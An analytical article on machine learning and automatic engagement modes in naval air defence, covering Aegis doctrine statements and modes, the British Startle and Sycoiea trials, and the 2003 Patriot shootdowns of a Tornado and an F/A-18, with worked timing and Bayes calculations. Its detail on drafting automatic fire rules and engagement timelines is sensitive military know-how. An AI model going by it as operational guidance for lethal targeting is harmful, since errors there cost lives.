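The best-documented purchase of machine learning for American destroyers is for the bridge. In October 2026 Applied Intuition, a Californian company that also makes software for driverless vehicles, announced its first production contract for the Intelligent Perception System. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) describes the installation as still to come, whereas the headline of The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* uses the present tense. The Navy has not named the five ships.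 Breaking Defense valued the contract at $25 million, a figure the company's announcement does not include.

The system will combine camera and infrared images, detect and classify vessels in them, and warn the bridge crew about any on a dangerous course. It has no announced role against aircraft or missiles. However, The Vanguard USA reports two plans that could make it relevant to the CIC. The company wants the same onboard computers to run other detection models later, and the system will create records of surface contacts that ships can share. A label assigned to a small boat for navigation could therefore reach an officer who is deciding whether the boat is a threat.

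Underwater uses also appear to be further along than air defence. Peck (2026), in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, reported a trial of AI-assisted sonar during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise. ExecutiveBiz describes a contract of nearly $100 million for software that helps uncrewed underwater vehicles learn to find mines. Crews hunting mines or submarines usually have longer to check an alert than a TAO has to check a missile, so success there would be weak evidence about air defence. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for AI to sort out confusing missile-defence data.

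### The Royal Navy's Startle and Sycoiea trials

The fullest public account of AI in a ship's air defence comes from Britain. In May 2021 the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster tested two AI applications, Startle and Sycoiea, during Formidable Shield, a three-week NATO exercise off Scotland and Norway. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* describes a test against a supersonic missile threat. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research agency, led the work.

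Startle, made by the British engineering company Roke, monitors the air picture and gives operators live alerts and recommendations. Roke described it as an "explainable" system that covers several sensor feeds. Mike Hook, its lead software architect, explained earlier in ITPro's *AI will help Royal Navy warships detect combat threats* that the software first picks out possible threats, then shifts its resources to checking whether they are real. For example, if a contact at 10,000 feet turned towards the carrier, Startle might raise an alert and then examine the contact's track more closely. The operator would still have to decide whether the alert mattered.

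CGI's Sycoiea, short for System Coordinating Integrated Effect Assignment (Scott, *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21’*), covers a later part of the engagement. It identifies the nearest threat and recommends how to deal with it, for a single ship or a group. It is closer to the decision to fire because a principal warfare officer who accepts its recommendation accepts both a target and a weapon. In the published accounts, neither application fires weapons by itself.

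It is unclear how much of either application learns from data. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) refers to "artificial intelligence and machine learning applications" but does not identify which parts are learned or what data they were trained on. A formula that weighs range, time and remaining missiles could match weapons to targets without machine learning.

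According to the Royal Navy, Sycoiea let teams identify incoming missiles and choose weapons faster than even the most experienced operator. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who used the software aboard Lancaster, said he could identify threats more quickly than usual and "even outwit the operations room". The public accounts give no times, number of attempts or rate of false alarms. Crews at a missile-defence exercise also expect missiles, and organisers normally keep airliners well away from live firings, so software that raised an alarm about every fast object could also have looked impressive. The trials therefore provide little evidence of whether the software helps a crew to recognise a friendly jet or an airliner.

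The Royal Navy does not appear to have announced that either application entered service or to have named a successor. Later British work has focused on collecting data and modernising existing systems. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a five-day trial at Portland Harbour, announced in May 2025. Teams recorded visual, infrared and radar data from ships, vehicles and aircraft so that developers could build and check target-recognition models. The trial did not test a decision aid with an operations room crew.

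A separate contract, called RECODE in the UK government's *Threat detection systems on Royal Navy warships upgraded*, covers the combat management system that British warships already use. BAE Systems' *RECODE* describes an eight-year programme with frequent software updates and quicker integration of new sensors and weapons. BAE Systems helped connect Startle and Sycoiea to ships' existing systems in 2021. RECODE could make it easier to add similar tools, but the company's description does not mention Startle or Sycoiea.

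### Software in development for Aegis and its successor

The US Navy funded a more ambitious use of machine learning for Aegis. Under a contract due to end in November 2023, Daniel H. Wagner Associates, an American software company, was to develop an agent that watches the shared tactical picture and alerts the watch team. People currently have to analyse that picture by hand, according to the company's *Artificial Intelligence Software-Based Autonomous Battle-space Monitoring Agent*. The company planned to train deep neural networks, which are models with many layers of adjustable numbers, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program makes many choices in a simulation, receives points for the results, and adjusts itself to earn more.

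The developers therefore have to express success in the mission as a score, and the score affects how readily the program recommends firing. Suppose they award 10 points for destroying an attacker and subtract 1 point for each missile used. If every missile hits and the program is designed to maximise its average score, it will recommend firing whenever a contact is more than 10% likely to be hostile. Subtracting another 100 points for hitting a friendly aircraft raises that threshold to about 92%. These numbers are invented, but any real score would involve a similar choice. The rules of engagement and the captain's orders normally determine how sure a crew must be before it fires, but a programmer could partly decide this months earlier, without the captain knowing.

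The company planned a laboratory demonstration for late 2023 and integration at a test site on land by mid-2024. Success at both stages meant "more correct and timely decision making" than a human achieves. This measure does not specify who judges whether a decision was correct, which is difficult to judge in ambiguous cases such as a silent aircraft flying towards a carrier. Neither stage seems to have a published result. Even if both succeeded, the agent would have been a prototype that worked in realistic conditions ashore.

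The project was also meant to serve the Integrated Combat System, a single software suite that the Navy hopes will merge Aegis and the self-defence system used on carriers and amphibious ships. In C4ISRNET's *How the US Navy is creating the nirvana of one combat system* (2023), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then director of surface warfare, said the suite was still a concept but should become a formal programme within two or three years. The suite's decision aids would compare the positions and missile stocks of several ships and suggest the option most likely to succeed. Later versions might also consider jamming and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

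These aids would mainly affect the air and missile defence commander, who currently assigns targets to ships. If two destroyers can both reach an incoming missile but one has few interceptors left, the software could recommend that the other fire. This would be useful if both ships' data were correct, but if they shared a wrong identification, the software would recommend firing at the wrong aircraft.

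Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, said related command-and-control tools relied mainly on modelling and simulation, C4ISRNET reported. He said they had perhaps just enough machine learning to filter out ideas that had failed or that users had not chosen before. Clark also hoped such tools would make American formations less predictable. The filtering may work against that aim, because a filter trained on commanders' past choices would tend to recommend what they usually do.

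Less than a year after Pyle called the suite a concept, Lockheed Martin wrote that the Navy "is deploying" AI-powered decision aids. The company may have meant other tools, or work in progress. Without a named system and ship, the statement is weak evidence that a TAO was using such an aid.

### Two design studies

Two studies from the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, examine the whole engagement sequence, which writers on naval AI often call the kill chain. Both propose ways to automate it, but neither put a tool on a ship.

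Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, modelled an incoming threat, calculated how long the defenders had to respond, and divided that time among the steps of the engagement. In the simulations that followed, people made the decisions under low stress, AI assisted them under moderate stress, and the system was fully automated under high stress. The design therefore gives software more of the decision as time runs short.

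A model like this can show which steps use up the available time and how much faster software would have to be to make a difference, but not that an actual program would identify aircraft correctly at that speed. The study lists the timing of human decisions, better threat models and simulations of several simultaneous engagements as future work. All three matter in a Red Sea raid, where the crew has to divide its attention among many contacts. The study also leaves the crew with the practical problem of transferring authority, because somebody has to decide when moderate stress has become high stress.

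Their adviser, Bonnie Johnson, then helped to write a study that asked which AI techniques suit which steps. Johnson, Green and colleagues, in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, published in March 2023, divided an engagement into 28 functions, from first detection to the final evaluation. They scored eight techniques for each function on four questions:

- What kind of output does the function need?
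- What kind of learning do the available data allow?
- How far must the technique be able to explain its answer?
- How many input variables are there?

A technique scored +1 if it suited the function, 0 if it was usable but not ideal, and −1 if it suited it badly. For confirming that a missile has hit, the team gave clustering +1 on all four questions, for a total of 4. Neural networks scored +1 for the number of inputs, 0 for output, and −1 each for learning and explanation, for a total of −1.

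The team narrowed its choices to four fairly simple techniques for the 28 functions. Clustering groups similar data, and the team chose it for 11 functions, including initial detection. Linear regression estimates a quantity, such as how urgent a threat is. Logistic regression estimates how likely something is to belong to a category, such as hostile or friendly. Association searches past data for if-then patterns. The team recommended either logistic regression or association for identifying a contact.

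The preference for techniques that people can understand is sensible for a CIC. The Navy, by contrast, was paying Wagner Associates to train deep neural networks for Aegis. But the scores are the team's subjective judgements, and none of the four questions measures accuracy on radar tracks, so the result is not evidence that clustering would outperform a neural network at sea. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledged that matching one technique to each function assumes a particular design. A system that handled several functions together might need different techniques.

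In two entries that bear directly on authority, the team assigned association to checking the rules of engagement and to issuing the order. Association can find that crews usually fired when certain conditions occurred together, but it cannot establish that they were allowed to. If the admiral had changed the weapon control order from free to tight an hour ago, patterns in last month's engagements would give the wrong answer, and a written rule or a person who had read the new order would be more reliable. The team did say it aimed to support human decision-makers, not necessarily to replace them, and that riskier functions often need human involvement.

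### What the US Navy's leaders said in 2026

In February 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said he was "not satisfied with where we are in the AI journey". According to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), the Navy was then piloting tools for forecasting maintenance, supporting decisions, tracking activity at sea, and managing networks of sensors and weapons. In his Fighting Instructions, published that week, Caudle argued that treating AI as experimental had slowed its adoption.

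Two days after Caudle spoke, Navy Secretary John Phelan was more confident at the same conference. FedTech reported his view that AI was proving useful in areas including sensor fusion and targeting, maintenance, and command and control. Both accounts can be true, since a pilot project can be useful before most ships have it. Each man also had a reason for his emphasis, as Caudle wanted faster adoption and Phelan was promoting the Navy's programme. Neither account includes an example of a trained model that a destroyer's crew uses to decide whether to fire.

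By July, Phelan's successor, Acting Secretary Hung Cao, had signed a seven-page strategy for data and AI. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that the strategy orders the department to create and maintain an authoritative inventory of AI uses. This suggests that the Navy did not yet have a complete list, which would help explain why outsiders struggle to find out what is in service.

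The strategy also orders the department to set up an "AI War Council" by the last quarter of 2026. One of its tasks is to authorise wartime changes to AI deployment permissions in advance. This could let new software reach ships much faster during a war, but a crew could then receive an unfamiliar decision aid when they had the least time to learn its faults. The published description does not suggest that the council would change who may order a missile fired.

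Cao wrote that American naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its allies in 2026. That record shows how much work air defence crews were doing, but it is not evidence for machine learning in particular, because the same ships used long-established radars, missiles and rule-based software.

### Speed, workload and an executive officer's demands

Supporters of these systems mostly promise faster decisions and less work for the crew. *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, an article published by the Center for International Maritime Security in July 2026, considers them from the position of a destroyer's executive officer (XO), the second-in-command. John Babick, who wrote it, is a retired naval officer who now works for EdgeRunner, a company that develops AI for local hardware. He therefore has a commercial interest in one of his main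 demands, that the software run entirely aboard the ship.

The demand is still reasonable, because enemy jamming can cut a ship's links and a captain may stop transmitting to avoid revealing the ship's position. Some plans for the Integrated Combat System might not meet this demand. C4ISRNET reported a Lockheed Martin executive as saying that ships could download software when they needed it instead of storing the whole library aboard. This would save space, but a crew that lost its link would be without any tool it had not already downloaded. Recommendations that draw on several ships' missile stocks would also become less reliable as the shared data aged.

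Babick also wants AI to reduce the crew's workload measurably. None of the published claims for Startle or Sycoiea meets that standard, and a faster alert does not necessarily save work. Suppose a tool saves an operator 10 seconds on a real threat but raises five false alarms that each take 5 seconds to dismiss. The operator loses 15 seconds overall. The tool could still be worth having if those 10 seconds saved the ship, so a trial would need to measure reaction time and workload separately.

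His third demand is that watchstanders can see the data behind a recommendation, how certain it is, and what it left out. Roke describes Startle as explainable, which suggests it may meet part of this demand. But an explanation helps only if there is time to read it. A TAO with seven minutes could compare a suggested identity with the aircraft's course and the flight schedule. With a missile 30 seconds away, the TAO would have to rely on what the crew had already learned about the software.

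Babick also demands that the software not disrupt the ship's networks, and that it fail noticeably enough for the crew to react before the failure becomes dangerous. He warns that sailors may lose the ability to work without it. If a CIC team comes to depend on AI to match tracks from different sensors, losing the AI in combat could leave the team worse off than if it had never used AI. He would treat AI as an addition the crew can do without, and would have an XO ask whether manual procedures still exist and whether the crew practises them.

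This advice suits a tool that prioritises alerts, but it cannot apply to everything in a combat system. Crews have relied on computers to guide missiles for decades because people cannot do the calculations fast enough. If a model became the only practical way to sort a very large raid, the ship would depend on it however well the crew had trained. The Navy would then need a backup system or spare equipment as well as manual drills.

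Babick expects AI to be immediately useful for sorting maintenance problems, summarising logs, finding emergency procedures and supporting training. These uses are also more modest than most of the proposals, and none involves judging whether a contact is hostile. He holds commanding officers entirely responsible for any recommendation they accept.

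## Choosing in advance what the combat system may do on its own

A captain can delegate engagements to the combat system as well as to the tactical action officer (TAO). Before a threat appears, the crew enters rules into Aegis and chooses how much of an engagement the software may carry out under those rules.

The option stems from the kind of attack Aegis was designed to counter. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then in charge of Aegis ballistic missile defence, recalled in a 2021 interview for CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the Navy expected Soviet bombers and warships to fire large numbers of missiles at a carrier group almost simultaneously. In a 1973 briefing, Wayne Meyer, the officer who led the project, named reaction time as one of the system's five basic requirements. Druggan said engineers still count delays inside the system in milliseconds.

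### Doctrine statements

Crews delegate to Aegis mainly through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules for handling tracks. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for combat system manuals, requires the manuals to cover how crews insert doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". They must also give each weapon's reaction time and the zones it must not fire into.

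Druggan distinguished weapons doctrine, which governs engagements, from the doctrine crews use to identify and display tracks. These rules can interact. For example, an identification rule might label any fast track that does not answer identification friend or foe (IFF) as hostile, while a weapons rule engages any hostile track within 20 nautical miles. An officer might find each rule reasonable on its own, but together they would make the ship fire at a fast aircraft within that range because its transponder is broken. Whoever writes the weapons rule therefore needs to know how tracks get their labels.

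Druggan said that weapons doctrine is rule-based. He also said that his engineers had used AI to search terabytes of test data and improve the algorithms that distinguish a ballistic missile's warhead from the objects around it. A watch officer could therefore read every condition in a doctrine statement and still rely on an input that machine learning had helped shape.

Crews also choose in advance where to concentrate the radar. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin told The War Zone that a tool called the Mission Planner lets them divide radar effort between ballistic missiles and other air threats, according to what they expect that day. If they guess wrong, they could lose some of the warning time their doctrine statements depend on.

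### A badly drawn rule

The wording of real doctrine statements is classified, so the following one is invented. A destroyer is escorting a carrier, and its officers expect an attack from the east. They enter this rule:

*If a track is east of the ship, within 25 nautical miles, closing, faster than 300 knots, below 12,000 feet and not answering IFF, engage it automatically.*

The officers chose 300 knots to include slower cruise missiles, and 12,000 feet to include missiles that dive on their target. Suppose a friendly F/A-18 with a broken transponder returns from a patrol in the east. The rule does not apply while the jet is at 20,000 feet, but the pilot then descends to land. When the jet passes through 12,000 feet at 340 knots, inside 25 miles, it meets every condition and the ship fires.

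The pilot has done nothing threatening, and the jet is still more than four minutes away. If the rule had left the decision to people, the TAO would have had time to check the flight schedule, call the carrier and query the track again.

The officers could prevent this by changing two of the numbers:

| Condition | Broad rule | Does the jet meet it? | Narrow rule | Does the jet meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
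| Direction | Closing from the east | Yes | Closing from the east | Yes |
| Distance | Within 25 nautical miles | Yes | Within 25 nautical miles | Yes |
| Speed | Over 300 knots | Yes | Over 500 knots | No |
| Height | Below 12,000 feet | Yes | Below 300 feet | No |
| IFF | No reply | Yes | No reply | Yes |

The narrow rule still covers a sea-skimming missile at 580 knots, but not a slow drone or a missile diving from high altitude. The crew would have to approve those engagements or write separate rules for them. The narrow rule could still cover a friendly jet flying very low and fast with a broken transponder, though few pilots would approach a carrier group that way.

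### From manual to Auto-Special

Besides writing the rules, the crew chooses how far the system may go in applying them. Druggan described four modes:

| Mode | What the system does | What is left to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies information | Every decision and order |
| Semi-automatic | Suggests an action | Accepting or rejecting it |
| Automatic | Takes the engagement up to the launch, and in some cases launches | Ordering the launch, or stopping it |
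| Auto-Special | Runs in full automatic | Setting the conditions beforehand, then supervising |

In this account, the system can launch by itself in both Automatic and Auto-Special. Druggan said only that Auto-Special was "very special" and that crews used it in certain situations. In either mode, a watchstander must first set the fire integrity switch to "firing" rather than "nonfiring". The crew can also choose whether the system waits for a person at the last step. An Aegis ship "in automatic" may therefore need a person's approval to launch, or it may launch unless a person vetoes it, and an outsider cannot tell which from the mode's name alone.

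Druggan said captains have these levels of control because they are accountable for every launch. He ran part of the Aegis programme, so his assurance that crews are comfortable with the automation is not independent evidence that they use it well.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, points out that a person activates an autonomous weapon before it selects a target. A captain who activates an automatic rule therefore has to consider how it would respond to every object that might fly past before the next review, including friendly aircraft that have not yet taken off.

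The Phalanx leaves even less for a person to do once it is on. It is a radar-guided, rapid-firing gun for missiles that have got through a ship's outer defences. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Aegis and the Army's Patriot among weapons that can select and engage targets themselves under defined conditions. If the gun opens fire at 2 km, a missile travelling at 300 m/s would hit the ship less than seven seconds later, and one at 850 m/s in under two and a half. In practice, the crew decides when to put the gun in automatic mode and when to take it out, for example before the ship's own helicopter returns. Druggan said the gun works against many anti-ship cruise missiles but not all, so a crew cannot safely hold back its own missiles and rely on the Phalanx to stop whatever gets through.

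### How many seconds the crew has

Whether a captain needs to delegate to the system depends largely on time. Consider a ship whose radar antenna is 15 metres above the water, and a missile flying at 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it crosses the radar horizon. A standard approximation, which allows for the slight bending of radio waves, multiplies the sum of the square roots of the two heights (in metres) by 4.12 to give the distance in kilometres:

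4.12 × (√15 + √5) ≈ 25 km

The captain wants to intercept the missile 8 km from the ship. An interceptor averaging 800 m/s takes 10 seconds to fly that far, so it must launch 10 seconds before the missile reaches that point. The missile travels 17 km between the horizon and the intercept. At 300 m/s this takes about 57 seconds, which leaves about 47 seconds before the interceptor must launch. At 850 m/s it takes 20 seconds, which leaves 10.

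The crew cannot use all of that time. The radar needs several echoes to form a track, and the system then has to evaluate the track and prepare a missile. The table uses an assumed 10 seconds for these steps because the real figures are classified.

| Missile speed | From horizon to 8 km | Left after interceptor's flight | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 57 s | 47 s | 37 s |
| 500 m/s | 34 s | 24 s | 14 s |
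| 850 m/s | 20 s | 10 s | 0 s |

The time left for a person to act, in seconds, is 17,000 divided by the missile's speed in metres per second, minus 20. If an alert TAO needs 15 seconds to hear the report, look at the track and order the launch, a ship that waits for approval can launch in time to intercept at 8 km only if the missile is slower than about 490 m/s.

At speeds between 490 and 850 m/s, a supervisor can still veto the engagement before launch. At 600 m/s, for example, the supervisor has about eight seconds to do so. That might be enough to act on an existing doubt, but hardly enough to investigate the track from the beginning. Giving the supervisor all eight seconds also forces the system to hold its missile until the last moment, which reduces the chance of a second shot if the first misses.

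When a threat approaches at 850 m/s, no one has time to make a decision before the interceptor must launch. The ship can intercept the threat only if the captain has delegated the engagement to the combat system beforehand. A supervisor could still try to abort the interceptor during its 10-second flight, if the weapon allows it. American policy permits this arrangement, as Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

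These results depend on assumptions, some of which a captain can change. Intercepting the 850 m/s missile at 4 km instead of 8 km gives the crew nearly 10 more seconds, but if the interceptor misses, the missile is less than five seconds from the ship. Earlier warning is a better way to gain time. If an aircraft detects the same missile 40 km out and the ship can fire on the aircraft's data, a person has about 18 seconds. Newer Aegis ships can already do this, but Druggan warned that each additional sensor in the chain adds delay and uncertainty about position.

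A raid further reduces the time for each decision. Thirty-seven seconds is enough for a TAO to consider one subsonic missile, but if six arrive together and the TAO takes them in turn, each gets about six seconds. Requiring approval might therefore be workable for any one of the missiles but not for all six at once.

### How Patriot came to rely on its automatic mode

The most detailed public evidence on the danger of delegating too much to a combat system comes from the US Army's Patriot, a land-based air and missile defence system. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Both countries involved investigated the shootdowns.

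Like Aegis, Patriot can be set to fire only when an operator orders it or to fire unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system that the Army built for nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected in such a war would have been an attack. Patriot operates in lower airspace, which it shares with friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement short of halting it.

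In its first guidance, in the 1980s, the Army told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for the semi-automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, believes that the Army was satisfied with the results and became complacent. He had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had some stake in being proved right, but the official inquiries support much of his account.

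In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". Operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the developers did not fully fix the misclassification problem and that the test results never reached operator training.

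### The Tornado, March 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The crew queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

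*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence, 2004) found that Patriot's classification rule contributed to the accident. Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile and lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

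Several other safeguards also failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery could still query the encrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. Planners had routed returning aircraft without accounting for the Patriot batteries. The Tornado's crew followed the published procedures for speed and height.

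The Patriot operators had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal reports that the newly trained crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the unit had shot down a real ballistic missile the day before. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. The crew may have been able to use some of that time for checking, but the inquiry's figure of about a minute is the better guide to what they could do.

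According to the inquiry, people gave the final approval to fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Human approval added little protection in this case because the operators were judging a label that a broad rule had produced, and their main check was an IFF query. The rule had already used the lack of an IFF reply as evidence, so checking it again gave them almost no new information.

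### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The batteries could leave the software in automatic, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Radar interference created a false track, which Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor had no ballistic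 missile to hit, and when it switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, the seeker found one of the F/A-18s.

An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight. Either way, the standby order, which was meant to add a human decision, had made that decision an easily missed part of a routine command to get the equipment ready.

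Aegis has a control that could cause the same mistake. If a captain leaves an automatic rule in force and relies on the fire integrity switch to prevent a launch, moving the switch to "firing" may authorise engagements that the rule has already prepared. The watchstander might think that moving the switch only readies the system. A crew could reduce this risk by checking which automatic rules are active and which tracks meet them before touching the switch.

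### What the Patriot record means for a ship

Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, certainly destroying eight and probably the ninth, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, did not conclude that the system had failed overall. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same period. The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for skies with over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

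When friendly sorties far outnumber real attacks, a system can be right about nearly every aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires. Suppose a classification rule mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would produce about four false alarms, alongside nine real attacks, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. Two of the 11 actual American engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, which is only one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. That figure is not an error rate for the software, because not every sortie passed near a Patriot battery.

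The board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot and changing its software, displays and training. It also found that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis were far from sharing one reliable air picture, and that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

A warship should have an advantage over an isolated Patriot battery because it has more sensors, a larger watch team and usually better communications, and its captain can attach conditions to automatic engagements. The 18% figure therefore cannot be applied to Aegis. The same basic error can still occur at sea. The War Zone reported that the crew of the USS Gettysburg had identified the jet they shot down as an anti-ship cruise missile.

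### Wide or narrow permission?

Saturation attack is the best argument for letting the system engage a wide range of targets. Druggan said planners must now consider cruise, ballistic and hypersonic missiles converging on a carrier group at once. No TAO could approve each shot in time. Even Hawley, one of the automatic mode's sharpest critics, thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles. He warns that operators who supervise too closely in such an attack could be overwhelmed and stop the system from firing when it needs to.

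People also make identification mistakes without automation. Work attributes the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner to overloaded commanders, and suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented it. He may be right, but better identification would also help a TAO under approval, so this argument does not by itself justify letting the system fire.

The reason for narrow permission is the number of friendly aircraft nearby. Work gives two examples of how much the surroundings matter. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, released a torpedo without human approval when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. The risk was very low because the mine ignored surface ships, no civilians travelled at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The Pentagon later developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that searched an area for missile launchers.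 It passed its tests, but officials never put it into service because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target grew with the area and duration of the search. A doctrine statement that covers every direction for a six-hour watch has a similar weakness.

A captain might reconcile these arguments by considering the time budget. The missiles that leave no time for approval are mostly the ones that look least like friendly aircraft. Nothing friendly approaches a ship at 850 m/s, 5 metres above the sea. A captain can let the system engage such a track automatically with little danger to pilots, and require approval for a contact at 10,000 feet and 340 knots, which takes minutes to arrive. The rule should use measured speed and height where possible, because an operator or another rule may have attached a label such as "missile" by mistake.

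False tracks complicate this solution. The "leaders" that crews see in the Red Sea appear to approach at 780 knots, or about 400 m/s, so a system that used speed alone might fire at one. The Karbala shootdown shows that a missile launched at a false track can still hit a friendly aircraft. Requiring the track to persist for a few more seconds, or to appear on a second sensor, would remove many false ones, but the ship may not have time for this against the fastest missiles.

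Raids by slower missiles and drones are harder to write rules for, because their speeds and heights overlap more with those of aircraft. The British inquiry's answer was to fit the criteria to the known threat. This works well if the intelligence is good, but a rule fitted exactly to known missiles may miss a new one. It would usually be safer to keep the conditions tight and widen them briefly once a raid is under way and friendly aircraft are clear. Work stresses that crews can return Aegis quickly to human control, which is particularly important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Someone on watch then has to be responsible for doing so before those aircraft return. Outside reviewers are unlikely to catch a rule that is too broad, because the Department of Defense exempts most supervised defence of crewed ships from its senior review.

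The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. A strike group could exclude a route to the carrier from automatic engagement, giving a pilot with a broken transponder a safer way back. The Tornado's loss suggests that the officers who write the doctrine statements and those who plan the routes need to check the statements against the routes before changing either. An attacker who discovered the corridor could send a missile down it, so the crew would still have to watch it closely and approve any engagement there themselves. That approval would come too late against an 850 m/s sea-skimming missile, so the captain would have to decide whether to exempt the corridor only above a certain height and allow automatic engagement below it.

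## Reading sensor data and probabilistic forecasts

When a captain excludes an engagement from the combat system's automatic rules, the tactical action officer (TAO) has to judge whether the contact is a threat, mostly from numbers on a screen. Some of these numbers look alike but mean different things, and the TAO cannot decide whether to fire from a probability alone, even a correct one.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

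A console could show track quality, identification confidence, a threat-ranking score and a forecast probability, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives invented values for the contact flying towards the carrier at 10,000 feet.

| Number | Question it answers | Possible value | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track quality | How well does the system know the object's position and motion? | 95 | What the object is |
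| Identification confidence | How likely is the label to be right? | 60% that it is friendly | What it will do next |
| Threat-ranking score | Which contact should the crew examine first? | 80, the highest on the screen | Whether it is hostile |
| Forecast probability | How likely is a stated event within a stated time? | 90% that it comes within 10 miles of the carrier in six minutes | Why it is coming |

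All four values could be correct for an American F/A-18 returning to land. A TAO who mistook the 95 for confidence in a "hostile" label, or the 90% for the chance of an attack, could shoot the aircraft down.

The ranking score is probably the easiest to misuse. Software can calculate it from speed, course and distance, and the software's designers can choose any scale, so a contact that scores 80 is not necessarily twice as likely to be hostile as one that scores 40. The TAO can use the scores to decide what to look at first, but not whether a contact is dangerous enough to shoot.

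The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. When an operator selected a track, the ship's consoles showed its tracking quality and its identity as separate items, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's radar tracked the airliner very well, but the crew had labelled it an F-14 fighter.

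### What silence on IFF is worth

Suppose that 5% of new tracks are missiles, the rest are friendly aircraft, missiles never answer identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, and friendly aircraft fail to answer 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 tracks, 50 missiles and 19 friendly aircraft will not answer. A track that does not answer therefore has about a 72% chance (50 out of 69) of being a missile.

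Now suppose the IFF equipment is faulty and friendly aircraft fail to answer 30% of the time. The same 1,000 tracks produce 50 silent missiles and 285 silent friendly aircraft, so a silent contact is a missile only about 15% of the time. This is an application of Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If *f* is the share of friendly aircraft that fail to answer:

P(missile, given no reply) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*f*)

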